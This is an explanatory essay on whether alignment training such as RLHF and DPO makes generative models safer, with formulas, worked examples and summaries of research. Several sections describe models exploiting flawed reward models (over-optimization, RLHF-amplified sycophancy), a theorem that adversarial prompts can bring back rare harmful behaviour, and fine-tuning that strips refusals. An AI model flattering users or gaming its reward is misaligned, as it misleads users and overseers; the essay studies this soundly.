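# Does Aligning Generative Models Make Them Safer and More Trustworthy? The Evidence and How to Test It

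## The claim, the training methods and the terms

A generative model is a computer program that produces new text, images, video or designs in response to a request, called a prompt. Developers first train the model on a very large body of existing material. They then train it further so that its behaviour fits what people intend, prefer or value. Any training step with that purpose is an alignment method. Developers often say that alignment methods make models safer and more trustworthy. This claim can mean several things, some of which need much more evidence than others.

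### What developers claim

OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT, stated an early, plain version of the claim when it replaced its large language model GPT-3 with a retrained model, InstructGPT. OpenAI's *Aligning language models to follow instructions* (2022) said the retraining was meant "to make our models safer, more helpful, and more aligned". Some months later, OpenAI's *Our approach to alignment research* (2022) extended the aim to future systems with general intelligence "aligned with human values".

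Anthropic's *Claude's Constitution* (2026), which sets out how its model Claude should behave, gives a causal argument for the claim. Anthropic attributes most foreseeable cases of unsafe AI to harmful values, limited knowledge, or a lack of the wisdom to turn good values and knowledge into good actions. If this is right, a model with good values and enough knowledge and wisdom should behave safely. By September 2026, OpenAI was using the claim as a selling point. Its launch page, *GPT-6 Astra*, presents "the world's most intelligent and aligned model" and tells customers that they can delegate tasks to it with greater confidence.

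The claim that alignment makes models safer can be tested only if "aligned" refers to a procedure. The test is then whether a model does less harm after a stated alignment method is applied than it did before. Some papers instead include safety in the definition of alignment. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022), the InstructGPT paper, counts a model as aligned if it is helpful, truthful and harmless. *Alignment and Safety of Diffusion Models via Reinforcement Learning and Reward Modeling* (Lamba, Ravish and colleagues, 2026), a survey of image models, defines safety as a subset of alignment. Under either definition, a model must be safe to count as aligned, so no experiment could find an aligned model that is unsafe.

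Even then, "less harm" can mean at least four things, in rising order of strength.

1. The ordinary-request claim: on everyday prompts, the model produces fewer harmful outputs after the training than before.
2. The pressure claim: it also produces fewer when users try to trick it, or when it meets situations unlike those in its training.
3. The real-use claim: people who use the finished product, and others whom its outputs affect, come to less harm.
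4. The net-harm claim: total harm falls, even after counting the extra use that a better model attracts and the misuse that it makes easier.

Evidence for one of these claims is not evidence for the next. A model may refuse a dangerous request when it is plainly worded but comply when the user wraps it in a story. The claim about ordinary requests then holds, but the claim about pressure fails. Developers test the two separately. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), the technical report that accompanies the model, has separate chapters on safety with difficult prompts, robustness and alignment. The robustness chapter covers jailbreaks (prompts built to get around a model's training) and prompt injection (hostile instructions hidden in material that the model reads).

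The real-use claim also depends on everything around the model. When it released InstructGPT, OpenAI wrote that safety depends on how developers deploy a model as well as on how the model behaves, and it promised to review applications, filter content and monitor for misuse. According to Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026), the two products are the same underlying model. Fable has strong safeguards against misuse in cybersecurity and biology and is open to all users, while organisations must apply for access to Mythos. If one product turned out to do less harm than the other, the safeguards and the choice of users would explain the difference, because the trained model is the same.

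The net-harm claim is the hardest to establish, and alignment methods could plausibly increase net harm. OpenAI acknowledged in 2022 that a model trained to follow instructions may be easier to misuse, since some people will instruct it to produce unsafe outputs. Net harm also depends on how much people use the model. Suppose training cuts harmful outputs from two in 10,000 to one in 10,000, but people like the new model so much that they use it three times as often. The number of harmful outputs would then rise by half, even though the rate had halved. Some harms are not found in any single output. OpenAI's *How we think about safety and alignment* lists social disruption, such as growing inequality, as a category of failure separate from human misuse and misaligned AI. A model could contribute to such disruption while doing exactly what each user asked.

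### From raw model to aligned model

What an alignment method changes in the model determines which of the four claims it could support. Language models are the clearest case. A language model assigns a probability to every possible next word, or piece of a word, given the text so far, and writes by repeatedly drawing from those probabilities. Developers first train it to predict the next word of text from the internet. That text includes falsehoods and abuse, and a model that predicts it well can reproduce them. Ouyang and colleagues call this objective misaligned because predicting a web page is a different task from following a user's instructions helpfully and safely.

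In the formulas below, $x$ is a prompt, $y$ is an answer, and $\pi(y \mid x)$ is the probability that a model gives answer $y$ to prompt $x$. The subscript $\theta$ in $\pi_\theta$ stands for the model's parameters, the billions of numbers that training adjusts.

Alignment usually starts with supervised fine-tuning (SFT), which is further training on examples of good answers. Training lowers the quantity

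$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{SFT}} = -\,\mathbb{E}_{(x,y)\sim\mathcal{D}}\left[\log \pi_\theta(y \mid x)\right]$$

where $\mathcal{D}$ is the collection of examples and $\mathbb{E}$ means the average over it. The quantity falls as the model gives higher probability to the example answers, so SFT is imitation. For InstructGPT, a team of about 40 contractors wrote model answers, and the SFT dataset held about 13,000 training prompts. Other developers skip the writing. Li, Krishna and Lakkaraju (2024), in *More RLHF, More Trust?*, fine-tuned their models on answers that people had preferred in earlier comparisons. Either way the model copies what the examples contain, faults included.

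Good examples are expensive to write, and people find it easier to judge which of two answers is better. The next step therefore uses preference data, which records the output that people, or a model standing in for them, preferred out of two or more. Ouyang and colleagues had contractors rank between four and nine answers to the same prompt. A ranking of four answers yields six pairs and a ranking of nine yields 36, so about 33,000 prompts yielded at least six times as many pairs. Any two of the contractors who produced the training data agreed only about 73% of the time.

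To turn such judgments into a training signal, developers assume that each answer has a hidden score, its reward $r$, and that a higher score makes an answer more likely to win a comparison. The usual form of this assumption is the Bradley-Terry model, which dates from 1952. As Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, set it out, the probability that people prefer answer $y_1$ to answer $y_2$ is

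$$\frac{e^{r_1}}{e^{r_1} + e^{r_2}} = \sigma(r_1 - r_2)$$

Here $r_1 = r(x,y_1)$ and $r_2 = r(x,y_2)$ are the rewards of the two answers to prompt $x$, and $\sigma$ is the logistic function, $\sigma(z) = 1/(1+e^{-z})$, which turns any number into a probability. If the rewards are equal, each answer has a 50% chance of being preferred. An answer whose reward is one point higher has a 73% chance, and one whose reward is three points higher has a 95% chance.

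Nobody can observe the hidden scores, so developers train a second network, the reward model $r_\phi$, to estimate them. It is typically a copy of the SFT model with a last layer that outputs a single number. Its training minimises

$$\mathcal{L}_R = -\,\mathbb{E}_{(x,y_w,y_l)\sim\mathcal{D}}\left[\log \sigma\big(r_\phi(x,y_w) - r_\phi(x,y_l)\big)\right]$$

where $y_w$ is the answer that won the comparison and $y_l$ the one that lost. The loss shrinks as the reward model scores winners further above losers.

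Two features of this scoring matter for safety. First, only the differences between scores affect the predictions. Rafailov and colleagues show that adding the same amount to the score of every answer to a prompt leaves all the predicted preferences unchanged. The scale therefore has no zero point, and no level on it means "harmless". If both answers in a pair are dangerous, the comparison still produces a winner. Second, *Direct Preference Optimization with an Offset* (2024) objects that Bradley-Terry gives the probability that one answer is preferred, but not how much better it is. A choice between two pleasant phrasings and a choice between safe and lethal advice are both recorded as one win and one loss.

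With a reward model in hand, developers can train the language model to score well on it. This is reinforcement learning from human feedback, or RLHF. The objective is

$$\max_{\pi_\theta}\; \mathbb{E}_{x\sim\mathcal{D},\,y\sim\pi_\theta(y\mid x)}\left[r_\phi(x,y)\right] - \beta\,\mathbb{D}_{\text{KL}}\left[\pi_\theta(y\mid x)\,\|\,\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)\right]$$

The first term is the average reward of the answers the model now writes. In the second, $\pi_{\text{ref}}$ is the starting model, normally the SFT model, and $\mathbb{D}_{\text{KL}}$ is the Kullback-Leibler divergence, a measure of how far the new model's probabilities have moved from the old ones. $\beta$ sets how heavily that movement is penalized. For an answer that has become ten times as likely as it was at the start, the penalty is $\beta \times \log 10$, or 0.23 points of reward if $\beta$ is 0.1. In practice an algorithm,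 most often proximal policy optimization (PPO), samples answers and adjusts the model towards those whose reward exceeds their penalty.

The penalty is needed because the reward model is only an estimate. It was trained on the starting model's answers, so its scores may be unreliable on very different text. Without the penalty, training could push the language model towards text that scores highly but that no person would like, or towards giving the same high-scoring answer to every prompt.

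How far the penalty holds a model back is easier to see in the solution of the objective, which has an exact form:

$$\pi_r(y\mid x) = \pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)\cdot\frac{e^{\,r(x,y)/\beta}}{Z(x)}$$

In the ideal trained model, $\pi_r$, the probability of each answer is its starting probability multiplied by a factor that grows with the reward, then rescaled by $Z(x)$ so that the probabilities add up to one. If the starting model gives two answers equally often and one scores a point higher, the trained model gives the higher-scoring answer 2.7 times as often as the other with $\beta = 1$, and about 22,000 times as often with $\beta = 0.1$. Models described as "trained with RLHF" can therefore differ greatly in how much the training changed them. An answer that the starting model could give never drops to probability zero if its score is finite, so training can make a harmful answer extremely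 rare but not impossible.

Direct preference optimization (DPO) reaches for the same solution by a shorter path. Rafailov and colleagues rearrange the last formula so that it expresses the reward in terms of the model:

$$r(x,y) = \beta \log\frac{\pi_r(y\mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)} + \beta\log Z(x)$$

The term with $Z(x)$ is the practical obstacle, because computing it means summing over every possible answer. But it is the same for all answers to one prompt, and Bradley-Terry uses only differences, so it cancels. What is left is a loss that needs no separate reward model and no sampling during training:

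$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{DPO}} = -\,\mathbb{E}\big[\log\sigma\big(\beta\,(g_w - g_l)\big)\big], \qquad g_i = \log\frac{\pi_\theta(y_i\mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_i\mid x)}$$

The average is again over the preference pairs. The terms $g_w$ and $g_l$ measure, on a logarithmic scale, how much more likely the winning and losing answers have become since training began. The loss falls when the model has raised the winning answer's probability by more than the losing answer's, and training gives the most weight to pairs that the model still ranks the wrong way round. This assumes that the Bradley-Terry model describes the data reasonably well. *Conditional Equivalence of DPO and RLHF* (2026) also treats the equivalence of the two methods as dependent on an implicit assumption, so a result for one need not hold for the other.

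The same scheme applies to image generators. Most are diffusion models, which are trained by adding noise to real images and teaching a network to remove it. The trained network starts from pure noise and removes it step by step to produce an image that fits the prompt. People compare two images for one prompt, a reward model learns to score the preferred image higher, and further training raises the generator's expected score. The reward is given only once the image is complete, so it is hard to tell which of the many steps contributed to it. Lamba and colleagues describe a reward that may be high for a photorealistic image that matches its prompt and low for an unsafe one. When a single score combines realism, fit to the prompt and safety, an increase does not show which of them improved.

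### What the preferences are about

None of these formulas contains a term for harm, so whatever a model learns about harm from this training comes from the data. In general preference training, people judge which output is better overall, with no separate safety target. Popular open preference datasets are of this kind. Li and colleagues note that they are usually crowdsourced and collected without explicit consideration of trustworthiness. In safety-targeted training, the data or the reward specifies particular harms or safe behaviours.

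Anthropic, for example, says Claude uses the company's constitution for the model to write training conversations and rank possible responses. The constitution puts being "broadly safe" (not undermining human oversight of AI) ahead of being helpful when the two conflict. Anthropic also warns of a gap between intended and actual behaviour. In work from June 2026, Jagadeesh, Arora and colleagues at OpenAI built a dataset of realistic situations around named traits, including truthfulness, fairness, awareness of risk and corrigibility (willingness to accept correction). They mixed a small share of this data into otherwise standard reinforcement learning.

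The line between general-purpose and safety-specific preference data is blurred. OpenAI screened the InstructGPT contractors for their skill with sensitive prompts, then trained the reward model on which output they preferred overall. Li and colleagues use an Anthropic dataset that they class as general-purpose, although it includes judgments of harmlessness as well as helpfulness. It also matters whose preferences the data record. Ouyang and colleagues say their procedure fits the model to the preferences of a specific group, mostly their contractors and researchers, and not to "human values" in any broader sense.

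### Quality, safety and trustworthiness

Output quality is how well an output meets the request and pleases those who judge it. Developers usually measure it by win rate, the share of comparisons in which judges prefer one model's output to another's. For InstructGPT, contractors also rated each answer from one to seven. They separately recorded whether it denigrated a protected group or contained sexual or violent content, which was sensible because a single rating would not have distinguished quality from harm.

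Safety means a low probability and low severity of harm to users and others under stated conditions of use. The practice of stating conditions comes from engineering. NIST's *AI Risks and Trustworthiness* (2023), part of the US standards agency's risk framework, which is now under revision, uses an international standard's definition of a safe system as one that does not endanger life, health, property or the environment under defined conditions. Ouyang and colleagues add psychological and social harm, which any definition for chatbots probably needs to include. If no conditions are stated, "safe" could refer to any of the four claims.

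Quality is usually measured by which answer people prefer, but they may prefer an answer that is no safer than the alternative, or even less safe. Suppose a parent asks how much fever medicine to give a small child. One answer gives a wrong and dangerous dose in a rambling paragraph, and another gives the same dose in a neat table with a kind word at the top. Most judges who do not know the right dose would prefer the table, although it is no safer. Now suppose a man asks for help moving his savings into a fund with guaranteed high returns. An answer that points out the signs of fraud and advises him to wait is safer than one that lists the steps, but he may well rate it lower because he wanted the steps.

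Trustworthiness is broader than safety. It covers the properties that would justify relying on a system, and authors list different ones. NIST names seven characteristics, while Li and colleagues test five aspects, which they chose because problems in these areas appear in models of all sizes, are easy to elicit, and have established tests. The table pairs the two lists, though the matches are loose.

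| NIST characteristic | Nearest aspect in Li and colleagues | What that aspect means in their tests |
|---|---|---|
| Valid and reliable | Truthfulness | Picking the correct answer to questions that invite false ones |
| Safe | Toxicity, in part | Producing offensive or harmful language |
| Fair, with harmful bias managed | Stereotypical bias | Agreeing with stereotypes about groups of people |
| Privacy-enhanced | Privacy | Revealing personal details that a user asked the model to protect |
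| Secure and resilient | None | |
| Accountable and transparent | None | |
| Explainable and interpretable | None | |
| No counterpart | Machine ethics | Recognising that a described action is morally wrong |

The three rows are empty mostly because NIST describes whole systems, including the organisations that run them, whereas Li and colleagues describe a model's outputs. Preference training cannot make a company accountable. Even on the shared rows, gains and losses can't simply be added up, because NIST holds that trustworthiness is only as strong as its weakest characteristic. A model that becomes better at ethics questions and worse at keeping secrets has not obviously become more trustworthy.

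Trust, as distinct from trustworthiness, is the reliance people place on a system, whether or not the system deserves it. NIST notes that transparency raises confidence in a system, but that a transparent system is not necessarily accurate, secure or fair. A chatbot's fluent, assured tone can also raise confidence without making the chatbot more reliable. So can sycophancy, which is agreeing with or flattering the user at the expense of accuracy or the user's interests. When OpenAI tells customers that they can delegate with greater confidence, it is inviting them to trust the model more, which is justified only if the model has become more trustworthy to match. Preference training rewards whatever judges like, including whatever wins their trust, but it improves trustworthiness only to the extent that those judges can tell a reliable answer from one that merely sounds reliable.

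## When theory says preference training lowers harm

The objective in preference training has no term for harm, but theory can still predict the effect on harm from how the reward model scores harmful outputs compared with harmless ones. Training makes harmful outputs rarer if they score lower and more common if they score higher. In the second case, training harder makes them more common still.

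### From reward to harm

The derivation starts from the ideal result of RLHF, the model $\pi_r$ that multiplies each answer's starting probability by $e^{r/\beta}$ and rescales. *How to post-train on a surrogate* (2026) contains a short proof that no other model does as well. For any candidate model $\mu$, the average reward minus the penalty for moving away from the starting model equals

$$\mathbb{E}_{\mu}[r] - \beta\,\mathbb{D}_{\text{KL}}[\mu\,\|\,\pi_{\text{ref}}] = \beta\log Z - \beta\,\mathbb{D}_{\text{KL}}[\mu\,\|\,\pi_r]$$

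The term $\beta \log Z$ is the same for every candidate. The divergence on the right is never negative and is zero only when $\mu = \pi_r$, so $\pi_r$ is the unique best model.

Now let $h(y)$ be the harm done by answer $y$. It can be 1 for a harmful answer and 0 for a harmless one, or a number that grows with severity. Write $t = 1/\beta$ for the training pressure, since a smaller $\beta$ lets the model move further from its starting point. For one prompt, the trained model's average harm is

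$$H(t) = \frac{\sum_y \pi_{\text{ref}}(y)\,h(y)\,e^{t\,r(y)}}{\sum_y \pi_{\text{ref}}(y)\,e^{t\,r(y)}}$$

Differentiating this fraction with respect to $t$ gives

$$\frac{dH}{dt} = \mathbb{E}_t[h\,r] - \mathbb{E}_t[h]\,\mathbb{E}_t[r] = \text{Cov}_t(h, r)$$

where the subscript $t$ means an average over the answers that the model gives at that pressure. The covariance is positive if more harmful answers tend to have higher rewards, and negative if they tend to have lower ones. As training pressure rises, then, harm changes at a rate equal to its covariance with the reward.

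When every answer is either harmful or harmless, the covariance takes a simpler form:

$$\text{Cov}_t(h,r) = p_t(1-p_t)\,\big(\bar r_{\text{harmful}} - \bar r_{\text{harmless}}\big)$$

Here $p_t$ is the current share of harmful answers, and the bars mark average rewards within each group. The gap between the averages determines whether this share rises or falls. The factor $p_t(1-p_t)$ affects the speed of the change, which is greatest when the model gives harmful answers about half the time and close to zero when it gives them almost always or almost never.

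Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, prove a matching result for the whole change since the start of training:

$$H(t) - H(0) = \frac{1}{Z}\,\text{Cov}_{\text{ref}}\big(h,\, e^{t\,r}\big)$$

Every term on the right-hand side comes from the starting model and the reward, so a developer could in principle estimate the change in harm before training. *Theoretical Limits of Language Model Alignment* (Monteiro Paes, Mackraz and colleagues, 2026) proves the same identity for any measured quantity. In the paper's experiments, fewer than a thousand sampled answers per prompt were usually enough to estimate the gain in reward, although strong training pressure required more.

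Suppose that 10% of the starting model's answers to a prompt are harmful and that every harmless answer scores 0. The table shows how much the share of harmful answers after ideal training depends on their scores.

| Score of harmful answers | Weak pressure ($\beta = 2$) | Medium pressure ($\beta = 0.5$) | Strong pressure ($\beta = 0.1$) |
|---|---|---|---|
| −1 | 6.3% | 1.5% | 0.0005% |
| 0 | 10% | 10% | 10% |
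| +1 | 15.5% | 45% | 99.96% |

A score of −1 shows how the middle column is calculated. Training multiplies the weight of harmful answers by $e^{-2}$, or 0.135, so it falls from 0.1 to 0.0135. Harmless answers keep their weight of 0.9, so the harmful share is 0.0135 out of 0.9135, or about 1.5%. With a score of +1, the multiplier is $e^{2}$, or 7.39, and the harmful share becomes 0.739 out of 1.639, or about 45%. A positive score for harmful answers is plausible, since some image reward models give high scores to harmful features.

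The middle row shows how training can improve quality without improving safety. Suppose half of the harmful answers and half of the harmless ones are well written, and good writing earns one extra point. With $\beta = 0.5$, training raises the share of well-written answers from 50% to 88%. People would clearly prefer the new model, but 10% of its answers would still be harmful.

Average scores at the start of training can also mislead. Suppose nine in ten of the harmful answers score −1, but the remaining one in ten are so polished that they score +3. Harmful answers then average −0.6, below the harmless ones. Under very weak training pressure ($\beta = 5$), the share of harmful answers falls from 10% to 9.3%. At $\beta = 0.5$ it climbs to 82%, because the exponential weighting gives the few high scorers most of the probability. Shapira and colleagues warn of this reversal. A test at light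 training pressure may therefore give the wrong sign for the effect of heavier training.

Shapira and colleagues tested whether real reward models score harm lower, using sycophancy as the harm. They added a user's mistake to factual questions, for instance a wrong answer that the user suggests while admitting doubt. For each prompt, they generated 64 answers that endorsed the mistake and 64 that corrected it, then scored them all with public reward models. On roughly 30–40% of the prompts, the answers that endorsed the mistake had the higher average score.

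They then used best-of-N sampling, which draws N answers from a model and keeps the one with the highest reward. As N grew, sycophancy rose on prompts where agreement scored higher and fell on the others, as the theory predicts. Best-of-N selects answers without changing the model, so this is not quite a test of training. But a model trained with PPO was also more sycophantic than the supervised model it started from.

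In this account, the fault begins with the raters who compare answers. Only comparisons between an agreeing answer and a correcting one determine the two groups' relative scores, so if raters tend to prefer agreement in those pairs, the reward model learns to prefer it too. The paper derives the smallest correction that stops training from increasing the fault, which is a penalty subtracted from the reward of each offending answer. In the example where harmful answers score +1, the penalty is exactly one point. Applying it requires a detector that can recognise the harm during training, and a model trained against a faulty detector may learn to exploit its errors. Adding such a penalty turns general preference training into safety-targeted training.

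The covariance result assumes that training reaches the ideal model, but Monteiro Paes and colleagues found that PPO and a related algorithm, GRPO, gained much less reward than the theoretical limit for the same distance from the starting model. This held on both a safety task and a summarisation task, although best-of-N came close to the limit. The formula therefore predicts the direction of change better than its size. The formula also holds the prompts fixed. In principle it applies to trick prompts as much as to plain ones, but a reward model's scores are least reliable on prompts unlike its training data. The result is therefore mainly relevant to the claim about ordinary requests, and supports that claim only where harmful answers score lower.

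### When the reward model is wrong

The KL penalty is there because a reward model's scores may be unreliable on text unlike its training data. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026), a statistical survey, points out that training can itself push the language model towards such text. The resulting failure is called reward over-optimization, in which the score keeps rising while the quality it was meant to measure falls.

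Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, made the classic measurements. Human judgments were too expensive for the number they needed, so they let a reward model with 6 billion parameters play the part of the humans. This "gold" model labelled 100,000 comparisons, which they used to train smaller reward models of between 3 million and 3 billion parameters. They then optimised language models against the small reward models and checked the results with the gold one. The gold score at first rose and then fell, and for reinforcement learning it followed the curve

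$$R(d) = d\,(a - b\log d), \qquad d = \sqrt{\mathbb{D}_{\text{KL}}[\pi\,\|\,\pi_{\text{ref}}]}$$

where $d$ measures the distance from the starting model, and $a$ and $b$ depend on the reward model and its data. The curve peaks at $d = e^{a/b - 1}$, and beyond that point further optimisation reduces true quality.

More comparisons and larger reward models gave better results, but with fewer than about 2,000 comparisons, reward models of every size did little better than chance. In these experiments, the KL penalty worked like stopping the training early, and it did not raise the gold score a model could reach at a given distance. Gao and colleagues cautioned that this finding might depend on their training settings.

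DPO has no separate reward model to exploit, but *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) reports that the same curve fits DPO and its relatives, using GPT-4's choices between answers as a proxy for true quality. *Catastrophic Goodhart* (2024) finds that the KL penalty fails as a safeguard when errors in the reward are heavy-tailed, meaning that very large errors are much more common than under a bell curve. A model can then gain a lot of false reward by giving slightly more probability to a few wildly overrated answers, and such a small shift incurs only a small penalty.

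Monteiro Paes and colleagues show that the damage can grow sharply with optimization pressure. Their formula for the loss contains the factor $e^{\varepsilon/\beta}$, where $\varepsilon$ is the error in an answer's score and a smaller $\beta$ means stronger optimization. Training therefore boosts an overrated answer as strongly as one that deserved the extra reward. Averaging the scores of several reward models helps if their errors differ and cancel out, but it doesn't remove a bias they all share, such as a bias toward flattery learned from the same raters.

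How hard developers can safely train therefore depends on how much preference data they have. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, model the problem as picking the best of many random candidates with the help of noisy comparisons. They find that the largest possible gain in true reward grows roughly as

$$\sqrt{\min\{\log M,\; K\}}$$

where $M$ is the number of comparisons and $K$ is the KL divergence that the developer allows. Once $K$ exceeds $\log M$, moving further from the starting model brings no more true gain and risks over-optimization. Data also yields slowly diminishing returns: going from a thousand comparisons to a million raises the ceiling by only about 41%. The law fitted their experiments closely. These used a 70-billion-parameter gold model and up to 300,000 comparisons.

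All these experiments measured a stand-in for preference, not harm, so they directly show only a loss of quality. Safety could suffer in the same way if the answers the reward model overrates include harmful ones. For example, a reward model may score common insults correctly but overrate an unusual kind of bad advice that its raters never saw. Light training would then reduce harm on everyday prompts, while heavier training with the same reward could increase it.

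### Rare behaviour can come back

Even when the reward is right, ideal training makes harmful answers rare but does not eliminate them. The lowest rate in the table, 0.0005%, is five harmful answers in a million. In *Fundamental Limitations of Alignment in Large Language Models*, Wolf, Avnery and colleagues (2023) examine how much a small remaining chance of harmful behaviour matters when someone is trying to elicit it.

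Wolf and colleagues treat a language model as a mixture of a well-behaved part and an ill-behaved part. Alignment gives the ill-behaved part a small weight. But the weights change with each prompt, and text that fits the ill-behaved part better raises that part's weight. They prove that if the initial weight is above zero, however small, some prompt exists that brings the model's behaviour as close as one likes to that of the ill-behaved part. Longer prompts can have a stronger effect. Placing a fixed instruction to behave well before the user's text makes this harder but does not prevent it.

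The proof requires the two parts to differ enough to be distinguished by their text, and it simplifies a language model by treating it as a combination of such parts. It shows that a prompt exists, but not that an attacker could easily find it. The theorem also leaves out measures that a product can add around the model, such as limiting the length of inputs, screening prompts and outputs, and closing the accounts of people who keep trying.

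Within those limits, the result counts against a strong form of the pressure claim, that alignment training alone could make a model safe against every attempt to trick it. It leaves open a weaker and more useful form, that training makes successful attacks much rarer or harder to carry out. Wolf and colleagues also report preliminary signs that RLHF makes undesired behaviours easier to distinguish from other behaviours. In their framework, this would make the undesired behaviours easier to bring out, but they left that question to future work.

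### Averaging people who disagree

A reward model gives each answer one score, as if a single person had made all the comparisons. Real raters disagree, including about what is harmful. Gölz, Haghtalab and Yang (2025), in *Distortion of AI Alignment*, ask how much the average user can lose as a result. They suppose that each user gets a benefit, or utility, between 0 and 1 from each answer, and they define a method's distortion as the worst case, over all possible populations, of

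$$\frac{\text{best achievable average utility}}{\text{average utility of the trained model}}$$

With a distortion of 2, users in the worst-case population get half the average benefit that they could have had.

In their model, a user picks answer 1 over answer 2 with probability $\sigma(k(u_1 - u_2))$, where $u_1$ and $u_2$ are that user's utilities and $k$ sets how consistently choices follow them. (The paper writes $\beta$ for $k$, but this $\beta$ is unrelated to the KL penalty.) At $k = 5$, a user who values one answer at 1 and another at 0 picks the better one 99% of the time.

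The loss arises because comparisons do not record how strongly people prefer an answer. Suppose a blunt answer about dieting is worth 1 to 60% of users and 0 to the other 40%, who have had eating disorders. A gentler answer is worth 0.8 to everyone, so it is better on average, at 0.8 against 0.6. But if choices are very consistent, at $k = 20$, the blunt answer wins 59% of comparisons, because each slight preference in the majority counts as much as each strong one in the minority. At $k = 5$, choices are noisier and the gentle answer wins 55%. People with weak preferences then choose less consistently than people with strong ones, so the results preserve some information about strength of preference.

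Some loss is unavoidable. Gölz and colleagues prove that if each user supplies one comparison, no method can guarantee a distortion below

$$\frac{k}{2}\cdot\frac{1+e^{-k}}{1-e^{-k}}$$

which is about 1.08 at $k = 1$ and 2.5 at $k = 5$. An alternative called Nash learning from human feedback achieves this bound. It looks for a model that no permitted rival would beat, on average, in head-to-head comparisons. RLHF and DPO have a worse guarantee. Their distortion is at least about $k$ when the model may move freely, and can grow exponentially in $k$ when it must stay near its starting point, as it normally must.

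*Distortion of AI Alignment Revisited*, a 2026 reply by Oko, Ulichney and colleagues, including Haghtalab from the original paper, narrows this result considerably. It traces the exponential loss to a mismatch between the answers that people compared and those that the starting model tends to give. If the compared answers come from the starting model itself, a version of RLHF that caps extreme rewards has distortion that grows only in proportion to $k$, which is the best possible up to a constant factor. When there is a mismatch, the reply describes the loss as relatively moderate unless the mismatch is extreme.

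The reply is the better guide when raters compare answers from the developer's own model. The original warning matters more for developers who reuse public preference datasets, because the answers in those datasets usually came from other models.

A policy can do well on average and still serve one group badly. Brodkey, Tamez and Roth (2026), in *Groupwise Distortion Guarantees for Preference-Based Alignment*, give an example with two equally common types of user. One type values only the first of two answers, and the other values only the second. Any policy that treats everyone alike yields an average utility of one half, while a policy that is given each user's type can yield 1. Their method learns from one comparison per user and matches the best possible bound for every group specified in advance, even when groups overlap. They tested it on comparisons simulated from people's ratings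 of four coffees. Distortion in the worst-served group was 1.08, compared with 1.28 for Nash learning. The method requires data on who belongs to which group, and a chatbot often cannot identify its vulnerable users.

Distortion measures benefit to users, so it bears on safety only indirectly. If raters cannot recognise a harmful answer, their choices will not reflect the harm. The average also excludes people who never use the model, and a refusal that protects one of them may lower utility for every user who asked. Low distortion would therefore support the ordinary-request claim only for harms to users that users can recognise.

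### How an aligned model could raise total harm

The results so far concern harm per answer, but net harm also depends on how much extra use a better model attracts. Besides increasing ordinary use, alignment may attract more dangerous users or change how fast the whole technology develops.

Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2025), in *Misalignment or misuse?*, develop the argument about dangerous users. They write mainly about future systems that surpass people at virtually all intellectual work, but suggest that a milder version may apply to current ones. Applied to the net-harm claim, the argument has five premises:

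1. Serious misuse requires a system that reliably carries out a person's plans.
2. Alignment methods make systems more predictable, useful and controllable, and so supply that reliability.
3. Some people who can use or modify the system intend harm. They may be customers, thieves who steal the model, or the developers themselves, acting freely or under a government's orders.
4. Safeguards will not stop all of them.
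5. The extra harm from misuse exceeds the harm that alignment prevents.

If all five premises are true, alignment raises total harm. Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung defend the first four and conclude that some influential alignment methods plausibly increase the risk of catastrophic misuse, though they call the matter "necessarily speculative". They do not argue for the fifth, because they also think that misaligned systems could be catastrophic. Without the fifth premise, the argument shows that alignment does some harm, but not that the harm outweighs the benefit.

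The first premise is weaker for simple misuse than for elaborate plans. Wolf and colleagues note that it takes little effort to provoke bad behaviour from a model without alignment training. Somebody who wants abusive text therefore hardly needs an obedient assistant. Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung have in mind misuse that does require one, such as getting a system to carry out a long series of technical steps.

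An obvious reply to the second premise is that alignment need not aim at obedience. Developers can train models to refuse, and they commonly train them to be harmless as well as helpful and honest. Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung agree in principle, since a system aligned with the interests of everyone who matters morally would leave no one's interests out. But they doubt that current training achieves this. Helpfulness and harmlessness conflict, and attackers exploit the conflict. A small amount of further training can also remove the refusals while leaving the model's abilities intact. They add that a model with no training in helpfulness or honesty would arguably be much less dangerous to begin with, even if nobody had taught it to refuse.

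A more capable system might have its own firm goal of resisting misuse. This conflicts with corrigibility, another safety aim, because a system that readily accepts correction from its developers will also accept it from whoever takes their place. Developers who want both properties must decide whose corrections the system should accept, and then protect that arrangement from theft and coercion.

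The fourth premise depends on measures outside the model. Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung recommend research on robustness, customer identity checks, outside risk assessments before release, legal liability, and several independent layers of defence. They expect most such measures to reduce misuse without making misalignment worse. Anthropic uses a defence of this kind when it sells one model in a safeguarded public version and a restricted version. Developers can't rely on this defence for open-weight models, whose parameters anyone can download, because users can retrain the model to remove the safeguards. The misuse argument is therefore strongest for open-weight models and weaker for those kept on a developer's own servers.

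The argument about speed, which concerns the technology as a whole, starts from the premise that preference training turns raw models into products people will pay for. Commercial success then attracts investment and competitors, which brings dangerous systems sooner and leaves less time to prepare. If losing that time does more harm than the training prevents, the net effect is harmful. Paul Christiano, who worked on the early development of RLHF at OpenAI, answered this argument in *Thoughts on the impact of RLHF research* (2023).

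Christiano's main reply was that RLHF made little difference to the timing. He argued that imitating good examples worked nearly as well and that others would have developed RLHF anyway. Holding it back would also have hidden how capable the models already were, so progress would later have come in a larger, more sudden jump. He thought safety researchers learn most from systems close to the dangerous kind, and that simple methods had to work before anyone could build better ones on them. He wrote that each project should address a real failure, and did not claim that all RLHF research is beneficial.

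A critic in the comments put the effect much higher, arguing that RLHF was nearly the only thing that separated ChatGPT from the earlier GPT-3, and that ChatGPT's success brought roughly $10 billion of extra investment in AI. After some discussion, Christiano and the critic agreed that this might be 2–5% of a year's total, but not on what it meant. Christiano guessed that not releasing ChatGPT would have delayed advanced AI by one to four weeks, while the critic's estimate was closer to eight to sixteen. The critic also worried that Microsoft and Google would now race each other and make regulation harder.

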